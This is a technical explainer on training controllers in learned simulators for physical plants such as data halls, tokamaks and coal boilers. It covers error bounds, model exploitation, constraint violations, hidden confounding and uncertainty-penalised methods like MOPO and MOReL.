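Many plant simulators are deterministic, meaning they predict a single temperature without probabilities. If the simulator predicts 24.03 °C and the aisle reaches 24.00 °C, the predicted and actual outcomes do not overlap, so $\varepsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 2, the same value it would take if the simulator were wrong by 20 °C.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measure the error as a distance instead. Their version is for deterministic systems that respond smoothly:

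$$|J_{real}(\pi) - J_{sim}(\pi)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{dyn}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's value as before, and $\varepsilon_{dyn}$ is the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state. $L_f$ is the most that a small difference in state or action can grow in one step, $L_r$ is how fast the reward changes with state and action, and $L_\pi$ is how strongly the controller reacts to a change in its readings. A prediction that misses by 0.03 °C now counts as a small error. The formula also has only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The other factor now depends on how quickly the plant and controller together damp an error. If they damp it quickly, a long horizon increases the bound much less.

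The result requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, which is a demanding condition. The room from the previous section fails it, even though its temperature settles. In that room, each step keeps 0.9 of the temperature difference, a unit of heating adds 0.2 °C, and the controller sets the heating to −0.5 times the difference. So $L_f$ is 0.9 and $L_\pi$ is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the product is $0.99 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.34$, and the result does not apply. The condition is strict because it allows for controllers whose reactions amplify an error, whereas feedback in a well-tuned building reduces it.

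Timor and colleagues checked the formula on 525 simulated cases in which they could calculate every constant, and it held in all of them. The real error was 1.5 per cent of the limit in the median case, but came within 0.1 per cent of the limit in the most extreme cases.

### Choosing a policy by its simulated score

So far the policy was fixed. Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. Call that one $\hat\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that would do best on the real plant. The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ splits into three brackets:

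$$J_{real}(\pi^*) - J_{real}(\hat\pi) = \big[J_{real}(\pi^*) - J_{sim}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{sim}(\pi^*) - J_{sim}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J_{sim}(\hat\pi) - J_{real}(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score in the simulator. Each of the other two is at most the largest value error among the policies compared, so the loss is at most twice that error. Lobel and Parr derive the bound this way, and *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets. With Lobel and Parr's tight limit of 33.1 on the value error, the chosen policy could fall short of the best one by up to 66.2 out of 100.

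This is again a worst case. If a simulator overstates every policy's score by 10 points, it still ranks the policies correctly and the loss is zero. Harm arises when the simulator understates the best policy's score or overstates the chosen one's, and optimisation makes the second error likely.

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score favours policies whose scores are too high, even when the simulator has no overall bias. Suppose that 100 policies are each truly worth 70 points, and that the simulator's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The top score will be about 75. With a million policies, it will be almost 80. Reinforcement learning finds overestimated policies more efficiently than random sampling does, because each update moves the policy in whichever direction raises the simulated score, whether the gain comes from better control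 or from a mistake in the simulator.

*Model exploitation* means that a policy scores well in a simulator by relying on its errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real system. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, every simulator reverses some pair unless its ranking agrees completely with the real one or it gives all the policies the same score. A simulator that gives only some unequal policies the same score must therefore also reverse a pair. The result also holds among policies that are close to the best.

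The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and it counts even negligible reversals. The paper therefore also calculates how long the horizon can be before large reversals become possible. Suppose $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, rewards are between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to rule out any pair that the simulator and the plant rank in opposite orders, each by more than 1 point. The effective horizon can then be at most about 15 steps, or 75 minutes at five minutes a step.

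*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an example of exploitation. Its learned simulators of a four-legged robot predicted held-out recordings accurately, but their 10,000 rows of training data contained no falls. Policies trained in simulators that used a single network fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes in those simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. The failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as a reference policy did. Logs from a well-run plant have the same weakness, because they contain few overheated halls or tripped chillers from which a network could learn to predict failures.

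### The fan-cooled hall

The hall from the first section shows the mechanism in a case simple enough to solve by hand. The numbers are invented. Let $u$ be the fan speed as a fraction of full speed, and suppose that the cold aisle really settles at

$$T_{real}(u) = 18 + \frac{6}{u}$$

degrees Celsius. The temperature rises steeply at low speeds because less air has to carry away the same heat. The old controller kept $u$ between 0.75 and 0.85, and over such a narrow range the curve looks straight. An engineer fits a line to the log:

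$$T_{sim}(u) = 25.5 - 9.375\,(u - 0.8)$$

On the logged range, the line is off by at most about 0.03 °C, less than most temperature sensors can resolve, so it would pass any test on held-out records.

The controller must now minimise fan power, which rises with the cube of $u$, while keeping the aisle at or below 30 °C. It therefore lowers the fan speed until the simulated temperature reaches the limit, at $u = 0.32$. At this speed the real hall reaches 36.75 °C.

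| Fan speed | Real temperature (°C) | Simulated temperature (°C) | Fan power (% of full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25.50 | 25.50 | 51 |
| 0.75 | 26.00 | 25.97 | 42 |
| 0.60 | 28.00 | 27.38 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 30.00 | 28.31 | 13 |
| 0.40 | 33.00 | 29.25 | 6 |
| 0.32 | 36.75 | 30.00 | 3 |

The slowest safe speed is 0.5. The simulator predicts 28.31 °C at that speed, which appears to leave a margin of 1.7 °C, so the optimiser keeps reducing the speed.

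The error has a simple form:

$$T_{real}(u) - T_{sim}(u) = \frac{9.375\,(u-0.8)^2}{u}$$

The error is never negative, so this simulator is too optimistic at every speed except 0.8. The error grows with the square of the distance from the old operating point, and at the chosen speed it is 216 times as large as at 0.75. The optimisation chooses slow fans because saving power requires them, not because it looks for errors. But the log contains no slow fans, and the simulator happens to predict temperatures that are too low at those speeds.

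Knowing the physics would have prevented this error. An engineer who expects the temperature rise to be inversely proportional to airflow would fit $T = a + b/u$ to the same log and, if the sensors were accurate, recover $a = 18$ and $b = 6$.

### Why a limit turns small errors into violations

In the hall, the simulator's figure for fan power was exactly right, and all the error was in the temperature, which enters the problem only through the limit. Many designers handle safety this way, by having the policy maximise its reward while keeping a separate running total, the *safety cost*, below a limit $\ell$. The total might increase by 1 for every step in which an aisle is too hot.

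The simulation lemma works for costs as well as rewards. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use it to show that the real cost $C_{real}(\pi)$ exceeds the simulated cost by at most

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \frac{c_{max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T(\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $c_{max}$ is the largest cost of one step and $\varepsilon_0$ is the mismatch in starting conditions. $\varepsilon_T(\pi)$ is half the summed difference in next-state probabilities, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. This is kinder than a maximum over all states, but it changes whenever training changes the policy. The horizon still enters squared. To guarantee at $\gamma = 0.99$ that the real cost exceeds the simulated one by no more than a single hot step, the simulator could misplace only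 about one ten-thousandth of the probability at each step.

Averaging over several simulators does not remove the problem. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) derives a similar inequality for policies trained across many variants of a simulator, and points out that the average cost over the variants can still be lower than the real cost.

Whether an error causes a violation depends on how much margin the policy leaves below the limit. A policy that keeps the simulated aisle at 27 °C can tolerate an error of 3 °C under a 30 °C limit. But running the hall warmer saves power, so a well-trained policy uses all of this margin and runs the simulated hall exactly at the limit. Any optimistic error, even 0.1 °C, then puts the real hall above the limit. A pessimistic error of the same size would only make the fans run slightly faster than necessary, wasting about 2.5 per cent of their power. This is how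 a policy can easily break constraints on the real system that it met throughout training, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) warns.

The obvious precaution is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. Tangri and Calliess show that if the policy runs the plant exactly at the stricter limit and the simulator is optimistic, the real plant always has less room to spare than the margin between the two limits. The margin has to cover the simulator's error at the operating point where the policy ends up, which tests on the log do not measure. In the hall, an engineer might choose a margin of 0.3 °C, about ten times the largest error on the records. The controller would then slow the fans to 0.352, and the hall would reach 35 °C. The margin needed for safety is 1.69 °C, or 54 times that largest error. A fixed margin that large would waste power near the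 old operating point, where the simulator is accurate, so some designers instead subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as predictions become more doubtful.

### Fitting the simulator to the policies that will use it

Ordinary calibration minimises the average error on the log, but training responds to the largest error that a policy can turn into reward. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to fit the simulator against that error directly:

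$$\min_{sim}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big|J_{real}(\pi) - J_{sim}(\pi)\big|$$

The paper treats fitting the simulator as a game. One player picks the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. The error that remains at the end is the largest value error over all the policies, so the policy that does best in the simulator falls short of the best policy on the real plant by at most twice that error. A simulator fitted this way can also ignore details that do not affect the reward. The paper's example is a television showing static in the background, which an ordinary simulator would be trained to predict.

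Searching through all policies at every round would take too long, so Dann and colleagues replace the policy player with a *critic*. This is a second neural network that learns to score real next states higher than simulated ones. The difference in scores estimates the simulator's one-step error, and the simulator adjusts to shrink it. For every policy under consideration, the value error is then at most

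$$\gamma\,L_v\,\kappa\,(\varepsilon_{model} + \varepsilon_{critic})$$

$L_v$ is how fast the simulated value changes with the state, $\varepsilon_{model}$ is the one-step error that the critic still detects, and $\varepsilon_{critic}$ allows for the critic's imperfection. The coverage constant $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between how often any of the policies visits a state and action and how often the data contain it. If the data lack something that a policy does, $\kappa$ is infinite and the guarantee is void. This is the case for the hall, whose log has no fan speeds below 0.75. Even with ideal data, $\kappa$ is at least 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, because it counts a policy's discounted visits over the whole horizon.

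The method therefore collects new data as it goes. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest value error is limited by the best possible score in a modified task. In this task, a policy acts in the real system and earns reward for reaching states where the simulator predicts badly. They train a policy on this task, add the data it collects and refit the simulator.

The new method was tested on five simulated control tasks, with initial data that under-represented the difficult regions, such as those where a hopping robot's foot strikes the ground. It reduced prediction error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with ordinary fitting. On the simplest task, a pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. That trade-off suits a simulator meant for training controllers. However, some of the improvement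 must come from extra data, because the new method could collect more where it was needed, while the ordinary simulator had only the initial data.

A second test was fairer because both methods had a million steps in the target environment. The researchers trained new policies entirely in the resulting simulators. Policies from the new simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those from the ordinary simulators failed on three. The ordinary method had collected its data with a policy that sought reward, so the data probably covered few of the conditions in which its predictions were poor. The test doesn't separate the effect of the new fitting objective from the effect of better data.

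In all of these tests, the "real" environment was a simulation. A real plant could not supply a million steps in any reasonable time. The error-seeking policy would also drive the equipment into the conditions that nobody can predict, and in the hall it would start by running the fans far below 75 per cent. The method looks more practical if engineers replace the plant with a detailed but slow physics-based simulator and use it to fit a faster one for training. The fast simulator would then share any errors in the detailed one, so engineers would still need to check for those against the plant.

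## Does a simulator that predicts the records well also train good controllers?

A simulator that predicts the records well does not reliably train good controllers. Engineers usually fit a learned simulator to predict the next recorded state, then use it to train a controller to maximise reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the difference between these two aims *objective mismatch*. In their experiments, better one-step predictions did not always come with better control. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed later work and reported that prediction accuracy and control performance are often uncorrelated. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes a direct test in which agents trained on deliberately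 mismatched prediction targets. Their predictions became much less accurate, but they kept substantial gains at their tasks.

A November 2026 study comes closer to plant control. It trained controllers in simulators of known accuracy, then ran them in a more trustworthy model.

### Sixteen simulators of one fusion machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, with the aim of producing energy from nuclear fusion. It is a good test bed because its controller must correct the coil voltages about a thousand times a second, mistakes show within a fraction of a second, and physicists can check a learned simulator against detailed solvers.

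Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, worked on the EXL-50U tokamak in China. A physics solver, which they had calibrated to one of its discharges, stood in for the machine. They used it to generate four datasets, all with the same existing controller and the same random noise in its voltages:

- The narrow dataset kept the physical constants and the target current (495 kiloamperes, kA) fixed.
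- The varied-physics dataset changed four constants, including the plasma's conductivity and inductance, by up to 30 per cent.
- The varied-targets dataset moved the target current from 495 kA to a random value between 200 and 700 kA.
- The combined dataset varied both.

The researchers trained a separate neural network on 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 rollouts from each of the four datasets, making 16 simulators. Each network predicts the next millisecond from the previous 30 milliseconds, then takes its own predictions as input. The researchers tested each simulator on held-out rollouts from all four settings. They divided each quantity's error by its usual scale and averaged the results.

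Finally, they trained a controller in each of the four simulators with the most data and ran it unchanged in the solver. They tested each controller under six conditions, with target currents of 400, 500 and 600 kA, each with normal and with altered constants. A full run lasted 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and any run that stopped earlier counted as a failure.

As the narrow simulator's training data grew from 500 to 5,000 rollouts, its error on familiar conditions fell from 0.345 to 0.135, but its error on the other three settings rose from 0.960 to 1.060. An engineer who tested it only on more records of the same kind would have seen it improve steadily. Only the simulator trained on the combined dataset had an average error that fell with every increase in data.

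| Training data (5,000 rollouts) | Error on familiar conditions | Mean error, all four settings | Runs completed | Average share of run reached | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.135 | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Varied physics | 0.157 | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Varied targets | 0.124 | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Combined | 0.437 | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

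The simulator with the highest prediction error produced the worst controller, but among the other three, lower error went with a worse controller. The combined simulator had the lowest error, 0.381, yet its controller's worst run ended at 43.2 per cent of the horizon. The varied-physics simulator had an error of 0.708, and its controller reached 94.2 per cent in its worst run.

The combined controller failed only once, in a run with normal constants and a target of 400 kA, well inside the range its training data covered. Its simulator's error was only 0.172 on held-out rollouts of this kind, with normal constants and changing targets. The narrow controller completed the same run, even though its training data contained no changes of target. The combined controller probably failed despite its simulator's low error because the held-out rollouts came from the old controller, while the new one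 took the plasma into different states. The study cannot confirm this because it reports no prediction errors along the new controllers' paths.

Running the controllers in their own simulators didn't reveal the problem either. All four completed their runs, although the current drifted below its target. Even a perfect simulator doesn't ensure smooth control. Shi and colleagues also trained a controller directly in the solver, and at 500 kA it completed its run but with much larger oscillations than the controllers trained in the learned simulators.

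The ranking of the three better controllers is fragile. There was one controller per simulator and one run per condition, so it depends on when three single runs happened to stop. All five failures in the table came with normal constants and none with altered ones, which suggests that the altered constants happened to make the task easier. The type of model also varied with the dataset: simulators trained on varied physics received the constants as an input, and the others did not. None of the controllers in this comparison ran on the machine. One counterexample is enough to show that a low average error does not guarantee a good controller, but four controllers can't show how often this happens. (The study also trained controllers with noise in their actions, which did worse.)

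### Three controllers on real tokamaks

Shi and colleagues describe earlier work in which a learned simulator tracked a rollout of 1,314 steps and simulated control stayed within tolerance. On the real machine, however, the plasma drifted off target in discharge 10311 after a learned controller took over from the conventional feedback loop at 1.6 seconds. Shi and colleagues present this one discharge as motivation and do not diagnose the drift.

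Other attempts have gone better. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator built entirely from 832 logged discharges of another Chinese tokamak, all under conventional control. A controller trained in it ran the real machine for 400 milliseconds and held the plasma's shape close to target. But the target was a copy of a past 300 kA discharge, so the controller had little need to go beyond the conditions in the logs. When the researchers trained a simulator on discharges of 300 to 600 kA and tested it at 700 kA, its predicted current was off by 152.6 kA. Adding two to four discharges at 700 kA to the training data cut the error by about 90 per cent, so most of the error came from a lack of data at that current.

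A crude simulator can also be good enough to train a working controller. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on a linear physics model that treats the plasma as a rigid conductor. The model reproduced the plasma's vertical position poorly, but this probably did little harm because a separate conventional loop stabilised that position in the experiments. The learned controller ran for up to 650 milliseconds, but it could not fully sustain discharges with a different plasma shape, which the model could not represent.

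### The operator who smells the fault

The two-action example from Linial and colleagues showed that a log of any length can mislead when operators act on something that no sensor records. *Invisible Data Curation Practices* (2021), a case study of building maintenance, followed janitors who knew far more about their buildings than the management system recorded. For example, a strange smell in a technical room could mean that equipment was overheating.

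Suppose a pump motor begins to overheat in one shift out of ten. No sensor records this fault, but the operator can usually smell it. The operator runs the ventilation fans fast in 90 per cent of the shifts with the fault and in 10 per cent of the others. Fast fans halve the risk that the pump trips, from 40 to 20 per cent with the fault and from 2 to 1 per cent without it.

In the log, the pump trips in 10.5 per cent of shifts with fast fans and 2.5 per cent of shifts with slow fans. Fast fans look dangerous because half of the shifts with fast fans also have the fault. A simulator that learns these two rates will predict held-out shifts as well as the recorded data allow. A controller trained in this simulator to avoid trips will keep the fans slow. The simulator will predict a trip rate of 2.5 per cent for that controller, but the real rate will be 5.8 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent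 under the operator and 2.9 per cent with the fans always fast.

This is *hidden confounding*: an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write the simulator that such a log produces as an average over the hidden factor $z$. For the pump, $z$ is whether the motor is overheating:

$$P(\text{trip} \mid \text{fans}) = \sum_z P(\text{trip} \mid \text{fans}, z)\,P(z \mid \text{fans})$$

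The term $P(\text{trip} \mid \text{fans}, z)$ describes the physics, while $P(z \mid \text{fans})$ comes from the operator's habits. In the log, the fault is present in 50 per cent of shifts with fast fans and about 1 per cent of those with slow fans. When a controller with no sense of smell takes over, both figures become 10 per cent, so the simulator is wrong even though nothing in the plant has changed.

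*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that adding good-quality logs did not help standard methods in control tasks where key factors were hidden.

Unrecorded state causes a different problem when it doesn't influence the actions. If the operator chose fan speeds without noticing the fault, the log would show the correct average trip rates, 2.9 per cent with fast fans and 5.8 per cent with slow ones. But the simulator's data would still not distinguish bad shifts from good ones. Its controller would have to run the fans fast in every shift to get the lower trip rate, wasting most of the extra power. More records would not help here either, but a temperature sensor on the motor would.

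Automatic controllers can create confounding too. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) points out that under feedback control, the recorded actions are correlated with unmeasured disturbances. This may be why the LSTM trained on office-building records predicted that extra cooling would warm a room.

### Breaking the link between action and circumstance

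Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that logs can fail to determine an action's effect either because nobody tried the action or because a variable missing from the logs affected both the action and the outcome. Recording a wider range of actions solves only the first problem. Yu also constructs a family of two-action problems in which any method that learns only from logs must do badly on at least one, even with unlimited records. In these problems, data collected by imposing a suitable action regardless of the circumstances are enough to choose correctly.

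For the pump, this could mean choosing the fan speed by coin toss for 400 shifts. The pump would trip in about 6 of the roughly 200 shifts with fast fans, whereas the simulator predicts 21. Across all 400 shifts, the experiment would cause about two more trips than if the operator had chosen the fan speed. That may be acceptable for a pump, but it would not be for a reactor or a power grid. The nudges that distinguished two equally good models of a room work on the same principle.

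Venkatesh and Malikopoulos propose a correction that needs no experiment. It uses recorded variables that reflect the hidden factor, as the motor's electric current might in this example. These variables must distinguish the hidden conditions, which is hard to verify when nobody has recorded those conditions. The method corrects only the reward, so its simulated transitions still average over the hidden factor in the proportions that the original operator's choices produced.

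### A benchmark with known faults

Linial and colleagues built a benchmark called B4MRL to measure how much such faults matter. It takes standard simulated tasks, mostly making a robot run, and treats the unaltered version as the real system. The researchers then damage either the simulator or the logs. In the simulator, they double gravity, weaken friction, hide a variable, blur sensor readings, or add noise to the robot's actions. In the logs, they create confounding by hiding or blurring variables that the robot used to choose its actions.

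The main results, reported in 2024, are for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The table below uses logs that mix mediocre and expert runs. Where there were two settings, it shows the more severe one. HyMOPO and H2O are hybrid methods that use both the simulator and the logs. HyMOPO learns a correction to the simulator's predictions, while H2O adjusts the value of simulated steps according to how far the simulator seems to be from the logs.

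| Fault | Best with simulator alone | Best with logs alone | HyMOPO | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity in the simulator | 35.3 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 41.2 |
| Noisy readings in the simulator | 49.0 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 33.9 |
| Vertical velocity missing from the simulator | 64.0 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 33.8 |
| Noisy actions in the simulator | 67.7 | 94.3 | 52.7 | 38.1 |
| Doubled gravity, and vertical velocity missing from the logs | 35.3 | 74.3 | 27.0 | 18.7 |

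HyMOPO performed well with doubled gravity. It improved little on these logs, which were already good, but with mediocre logs it scored 72.9, against 66.1 for the best method that used logs alone. It did less well with the other faults. With noisy actions, both hybrids did worse than either source alone, and removing the vertical velocity from the logs cut HyMOPO's score from 95.1 to 27.0.

With the velocity missing, adding expert runs to the mediocre ones lowered the scores of two methods that train in a learned or corrected simulator. HyMOPO's score fell from 35.2 to 27.0, and that of MOPO, which learns its simulator from the logs alone, fell from 29.4 to 2.9. The score of TD3-BC, which stays close to the recorded actions, rose from 46.1 to 74.3.

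The missing vertical velocity alone may explain most of the drop in HyMOPO's score, although Linial and colleagues attribute much of the damage to confounding. They made a second set of mediocre logs with a robot that could not sense its vertical velocity, so the velocity was missing without being a confounder. HyMOPO scored 37.1 on those logs, hardly better than its 35.2 on the confounded ones. The comparison is rough because different robots produced the two sets. HyMOPO also ran with its penalty for uncertain predictions set to zero, so these scores do not show how a more cautious version would do.

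### Errors worth measuring

Held-out records from the old controller are a poor test of a training simulator, because the simulator is needed mainly to predict the effects of actions that controller would not have taken. Records in which somebody set the actions independently of the plant's condition, such as those from the coin-toss shifts, are a better test. After a short trial of the new controller, engineers can also replay its actions through the simulator and compare the results with the measurements. Wu and colleagues did this when they gave their controller a target plasma shape outside those used in training, and the simulator reproduced the measured trend.

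The rollouts in the test should be as long as those the controller will face. Suppose that a simulator is off by 0.01 °C in the same direction at every step, and that a fraction $\varphi$ of any existing error carries over to the next step. The error then approaches

$$\frac{0.01}{1-\varphi}$$

which is 0.1 °C for $\varphi = 0.9$ and 1 °C for $\varphi = 0.99$. A one-step test gives 0.01 °C in both cases. Lippi derives a matrix version of this formula for the drift that a controller's own slightly wrong parameters cause. Shi and colleagues trained their simulators on predictions of up to ten steps, while their controllers ran for 400.

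Engineers can avoid some of this build-up by simulating only what the controller can influence. For buildings, *Counter-Dyna* takes weather and price forecasts unchanged from the data and predicts only the variables that depend on the control actions.

Even a long rollout is an easy test if it replays recorded actions, because those actions stay the same whatever mistakes the simulator makes. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes stricter tests that run several policies in the simulator and check whether they rank in the same order on the real system. Training depends on the simulator ranking policies correctly, but testing this requires running all the policies on the real system.

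Evaluations also need to report results separately for each condition, with the worst one clearly shown. In the EXL-50U study, three controllers each completed five of six runs, but their failures came at steps 173, 273 and 377. For a cooling plant, this would mean separate scores for a heatwave, a nearly idle hall and a failed fan. Each condition would need several runs, because the worst result from six single runs may only be bad luck.

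## How did one system combine logs and simulation to run coal-fired boilers?

DeepThermal is a control system for coal-fired power stations, built at the Chinese technology company JD. Its designers trained it on both operators' records and a learned simulator, which they assumed from the start would be wrong in places. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021; presented at AAAI 2022) describes how the system was built and lists four power stations in China that use it.

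### A boiler with a hundred controls

In a coal-fired unit, mills grind the coal to powder. The burner then injects coal and air at 20 to 48 points, and the air valve at each point must be set correctly for a large fireball to form in the centre. The heat turns water into steam, which drives a turbine. Most modern units already burn coal with an efficiency of 90 to 94 per cent, so any further gain will be small. But a gain of half a per cent on a 600-megawatt (MW) unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

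At most Chinese plants, how well a boiler runs depends heavily on the operators' skill. Zhan and colleagues used one to two years of operating records from each plant and left out older ones because the equipment had since changed. The records covered more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. The researchers merged sensors that measured similar things and controls that worked the same way, which left 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 controls. With one record every 20 to 30 seconds, this gave one to two million records, which cover only a small part of what the controls can do. If each of 30 controls had only two settings, there would be over a billion combinations, and two million records could contain at most one in 500 of them.

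The reward is 0.8 times the combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times the reduction in nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants. The unit must also deliver the required load, keep the pressure inside the furnace below that outside, and stay within temperature limits. Breaking any of these limits adds a penalty. Experts chose weights to combine the penalties into one safety cost, and the policy must solve

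$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le \ell$$

where $R$ is the expected discounted reward, $C$ is the expected discounted safety cost and $\ell$ is its limit.

### A simulator that follows the coal

Zhan and colleagues considered an accurate physics-based simulator impossible for a system this complex, especially because parts of the boiler are too hot for sensors. They instead trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and divided it into three blocks, one for each stage of the plant. The first block predicts the coal mills' next readings from their controls and from outside factors such as air temperature and coal chemistry. Its memory is an input to the combustion block, whose memory is an input to the steam block.

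The network reads 20 past records and predicts the next ten, which is three to five minutes ahead. To limit drift, the researchers replaced some of the recorded inputs with the network's own predictions during training and added noise that gradually faded. Unlike the office-building network of Goldfeder and colleagues, this one has no rule that forces the readings to move in the right direction in response to an action.

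It is hard to tell how accurate the simulator is because the published error figures are inconsistent. The February 2021 version of *DeepThermal* gives the simulator an average absolute error of 0.0155, against 0.0250 for an ordinary LSTM, which would make it about 1.6 times as accurate. The later version gives 0.00155 against 0.0250, which would make it 16 times as accurate. Several digits match across the two tables, but the decimal points have moved. Both tables also give the simulator a root-mean-square error smaller than its average absolute error, which is mathematically impossible for one set of errors. The February figures would make sense if the researchers had forgotten to take the square root. The simulator would then be about 1.6 times as accurate as the LSTM on both measures, which seems more believable. Each table also reports errors only for the whole boiler, so it doesn't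 show which readings the simulator predicts badly.

### Penalising doubt, or stopping at it

Two methods from May 2020 had already tackled the problem of training in a simulator that is only reliable in places. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward of every simulated step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the simulator's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

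The argument for this starts from an exact equation. The gap between a policy's simulated and real values is $\gamma$ times the sum of its one-step errors, where each error is the difference that a wrong next state makes to the policy's real value. Suppose that $u$ is never smaller than the simulator's true error, measured as the summed difference in next-state probabilities, and that $\lambda = \gamma r_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{max}$ is the largest reward. The penalty then covers the worst that each error can do. A policy's score in the penalised simulator can't exceed its real value, so training pushes up a lower bound on real performance. The policy $\hat\pi$ that comes out satisfies

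$$J_{real}(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\big[J_{real}(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

where $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's path in the simulator. The operators' own policy is one of the candidates on the right, and the simulator should be fairly accurate along its path. The new policy should therefore do at least about as well as the operators.

The theoretical penalty is very large, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99. The earlier simulator that halved a chiller's risk of tripping had an error of 0.01, so the penalty would be 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tune $\lambda$ by hand. To estimate $u$, they train several networks that each predict a range for the next state, and use the widest range. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

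The penalty still worked well in tests on simulated robots, where it improved the score on 11 of 12 logs. A policy trained with the penalty can also do much better than the best run in its log. In another task, the log recorded a robot running, and the new policy had to make it jump as well. The best run in the log scored 1,809 under the new reward, a policy trained without the penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO, which uses the penalty, scored 4,017.

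Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, stop the rollout instead. They train four networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the rollout enters a state called HALT, where it stays and collects a low reward forever. This caution can lower the value of the learned policy, especially if the best policy would enter the unknown region early. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values range from −100 to 100, and the relevant term in the bound on this loss is $200 \times 0.99^T$ if the best policy enters the region after $T$ steps. This term is 73 for 100 steps and 1.3 for 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method that learns from the log alone can do much better in the worst case.

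In their experiments without HALT, the policies for three of the four robots improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training as they came to exploit the simulator's errors. With HALT, learning was stable, and the simulated score never rose far above the real one.

Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty has an advantage over a hard stop, because the policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar conditions. The scores are mixed. On 12 standard logs, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, but MOPO did better on all four HalfCheetah robot logs. Later researchers have combined the two ideas. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the penalty and the early stop as parts that a designer can combine, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends doubtful rollouts with zero further reward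 instead of a large penalty.

### Two tests for every simulated step

Both methods estimate the simulator's reliability from the predictions of networks trained on the same log, so they can miss a mistake that all the networks share. MORE, the algorithm in DeepThermal, adds a test that depends only on the log.

MORE first trains the policy on the log alone. It also trains *critics*, networks that estimate future reward or future safety cost. Then, in a loop, it draws a batch of logged records, feeds the simulator the recorded sequences to set its memory, and runs the current policy in the simulator for a short rollout from each logged state. These rollouts lasted one or five steps in the benchmark tests.

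MORE first tests sensitivity by adding small random noise to the state and action several times and measuring how much the prediction varies. If it varies too much, MORE discards the step. The threshold is a percentile of the same measure across the logged steps, so at the 70th percentile, 30 per cent of them would fail. In the published algorithm, the rollout then continues from the predicted state, even though the step that led there failed the test, whereas MOReL would have stopped the rollout.

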